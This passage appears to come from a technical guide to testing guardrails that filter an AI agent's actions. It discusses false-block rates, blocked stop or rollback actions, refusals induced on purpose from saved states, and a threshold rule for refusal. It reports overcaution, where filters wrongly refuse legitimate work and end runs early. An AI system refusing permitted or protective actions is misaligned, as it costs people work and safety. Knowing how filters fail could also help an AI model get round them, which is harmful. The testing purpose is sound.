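Although the number of safe runs was the same with and without the guardrail, one unsafe run became safe and one safe run ended early because the guardrail kept refusing. A test should therefore compare the same tasks with and without the filter, and separately count the harms that occur only with the filter. Each task needs many runs in both conditions, because Ray's reruns showed how much results vary by chance.

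The tester also has to look for harms other than the one the filter is meant to prevent, and check what state a stopped run leaves behind, because a half-finished database conversion may be worse than one that never started.

Protective actions need their own test, because an average false-block rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose 10,000 legitimate calls include 20 attempts to stop, roll back or raise an alarm. A filter that refuses all 20 and nothing else has a false-block rate of only 0.2 percent. A tester needs about 300 independent trials with no refusals to show with 95 percent confidence that the filter refuses fewer than 1 percent of necessary protective actions. The trials should include repeated attempts during the same emergency, because the filter will refuse every retry if its error has a lasting cause. A late approval should count as a refusal.

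Ordinary runs may contain too few wrongful refusals to show what they lead to. If a filter refuses 0.4 percent of acceptable calls, 10,000 such calls produce only about 40 examples. A tester can get more by causing refusals deliberately:

1. Save the complete state of a test system just before an acceptable action.
2. Continue many times from that state with the action allowed.
3. Continue equally often with the action refused, using the filter's normal message.
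4. Compare the harms, lost work and number of further proposals.

This measures Γ in Ray's rule, which is how much a refusal changes later losses. Suppose harm follows in 60 of 2,000 runs after a refusal and in 20 of 2,000 runs after an approval, so a refusal adds 2 percentage points to the chance of harm. If a harm is 20 times as bad as a false block, Γ is 0.4, not counting lost work. The filter should then refuse only when the chance of a violation is at least 6.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent if Γ were zero.

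The tester should also try to steer the agent by searching for the few refusals that lead to the worst result. Random refusals would probably miss a harmful path that depends on three particular refusals. These trials should run in a sandbox, where the tester can restore the state and nobody gets hurt. The operator has to repeat them when the agent's model changes, because the new model may respond differently to the same refusal.
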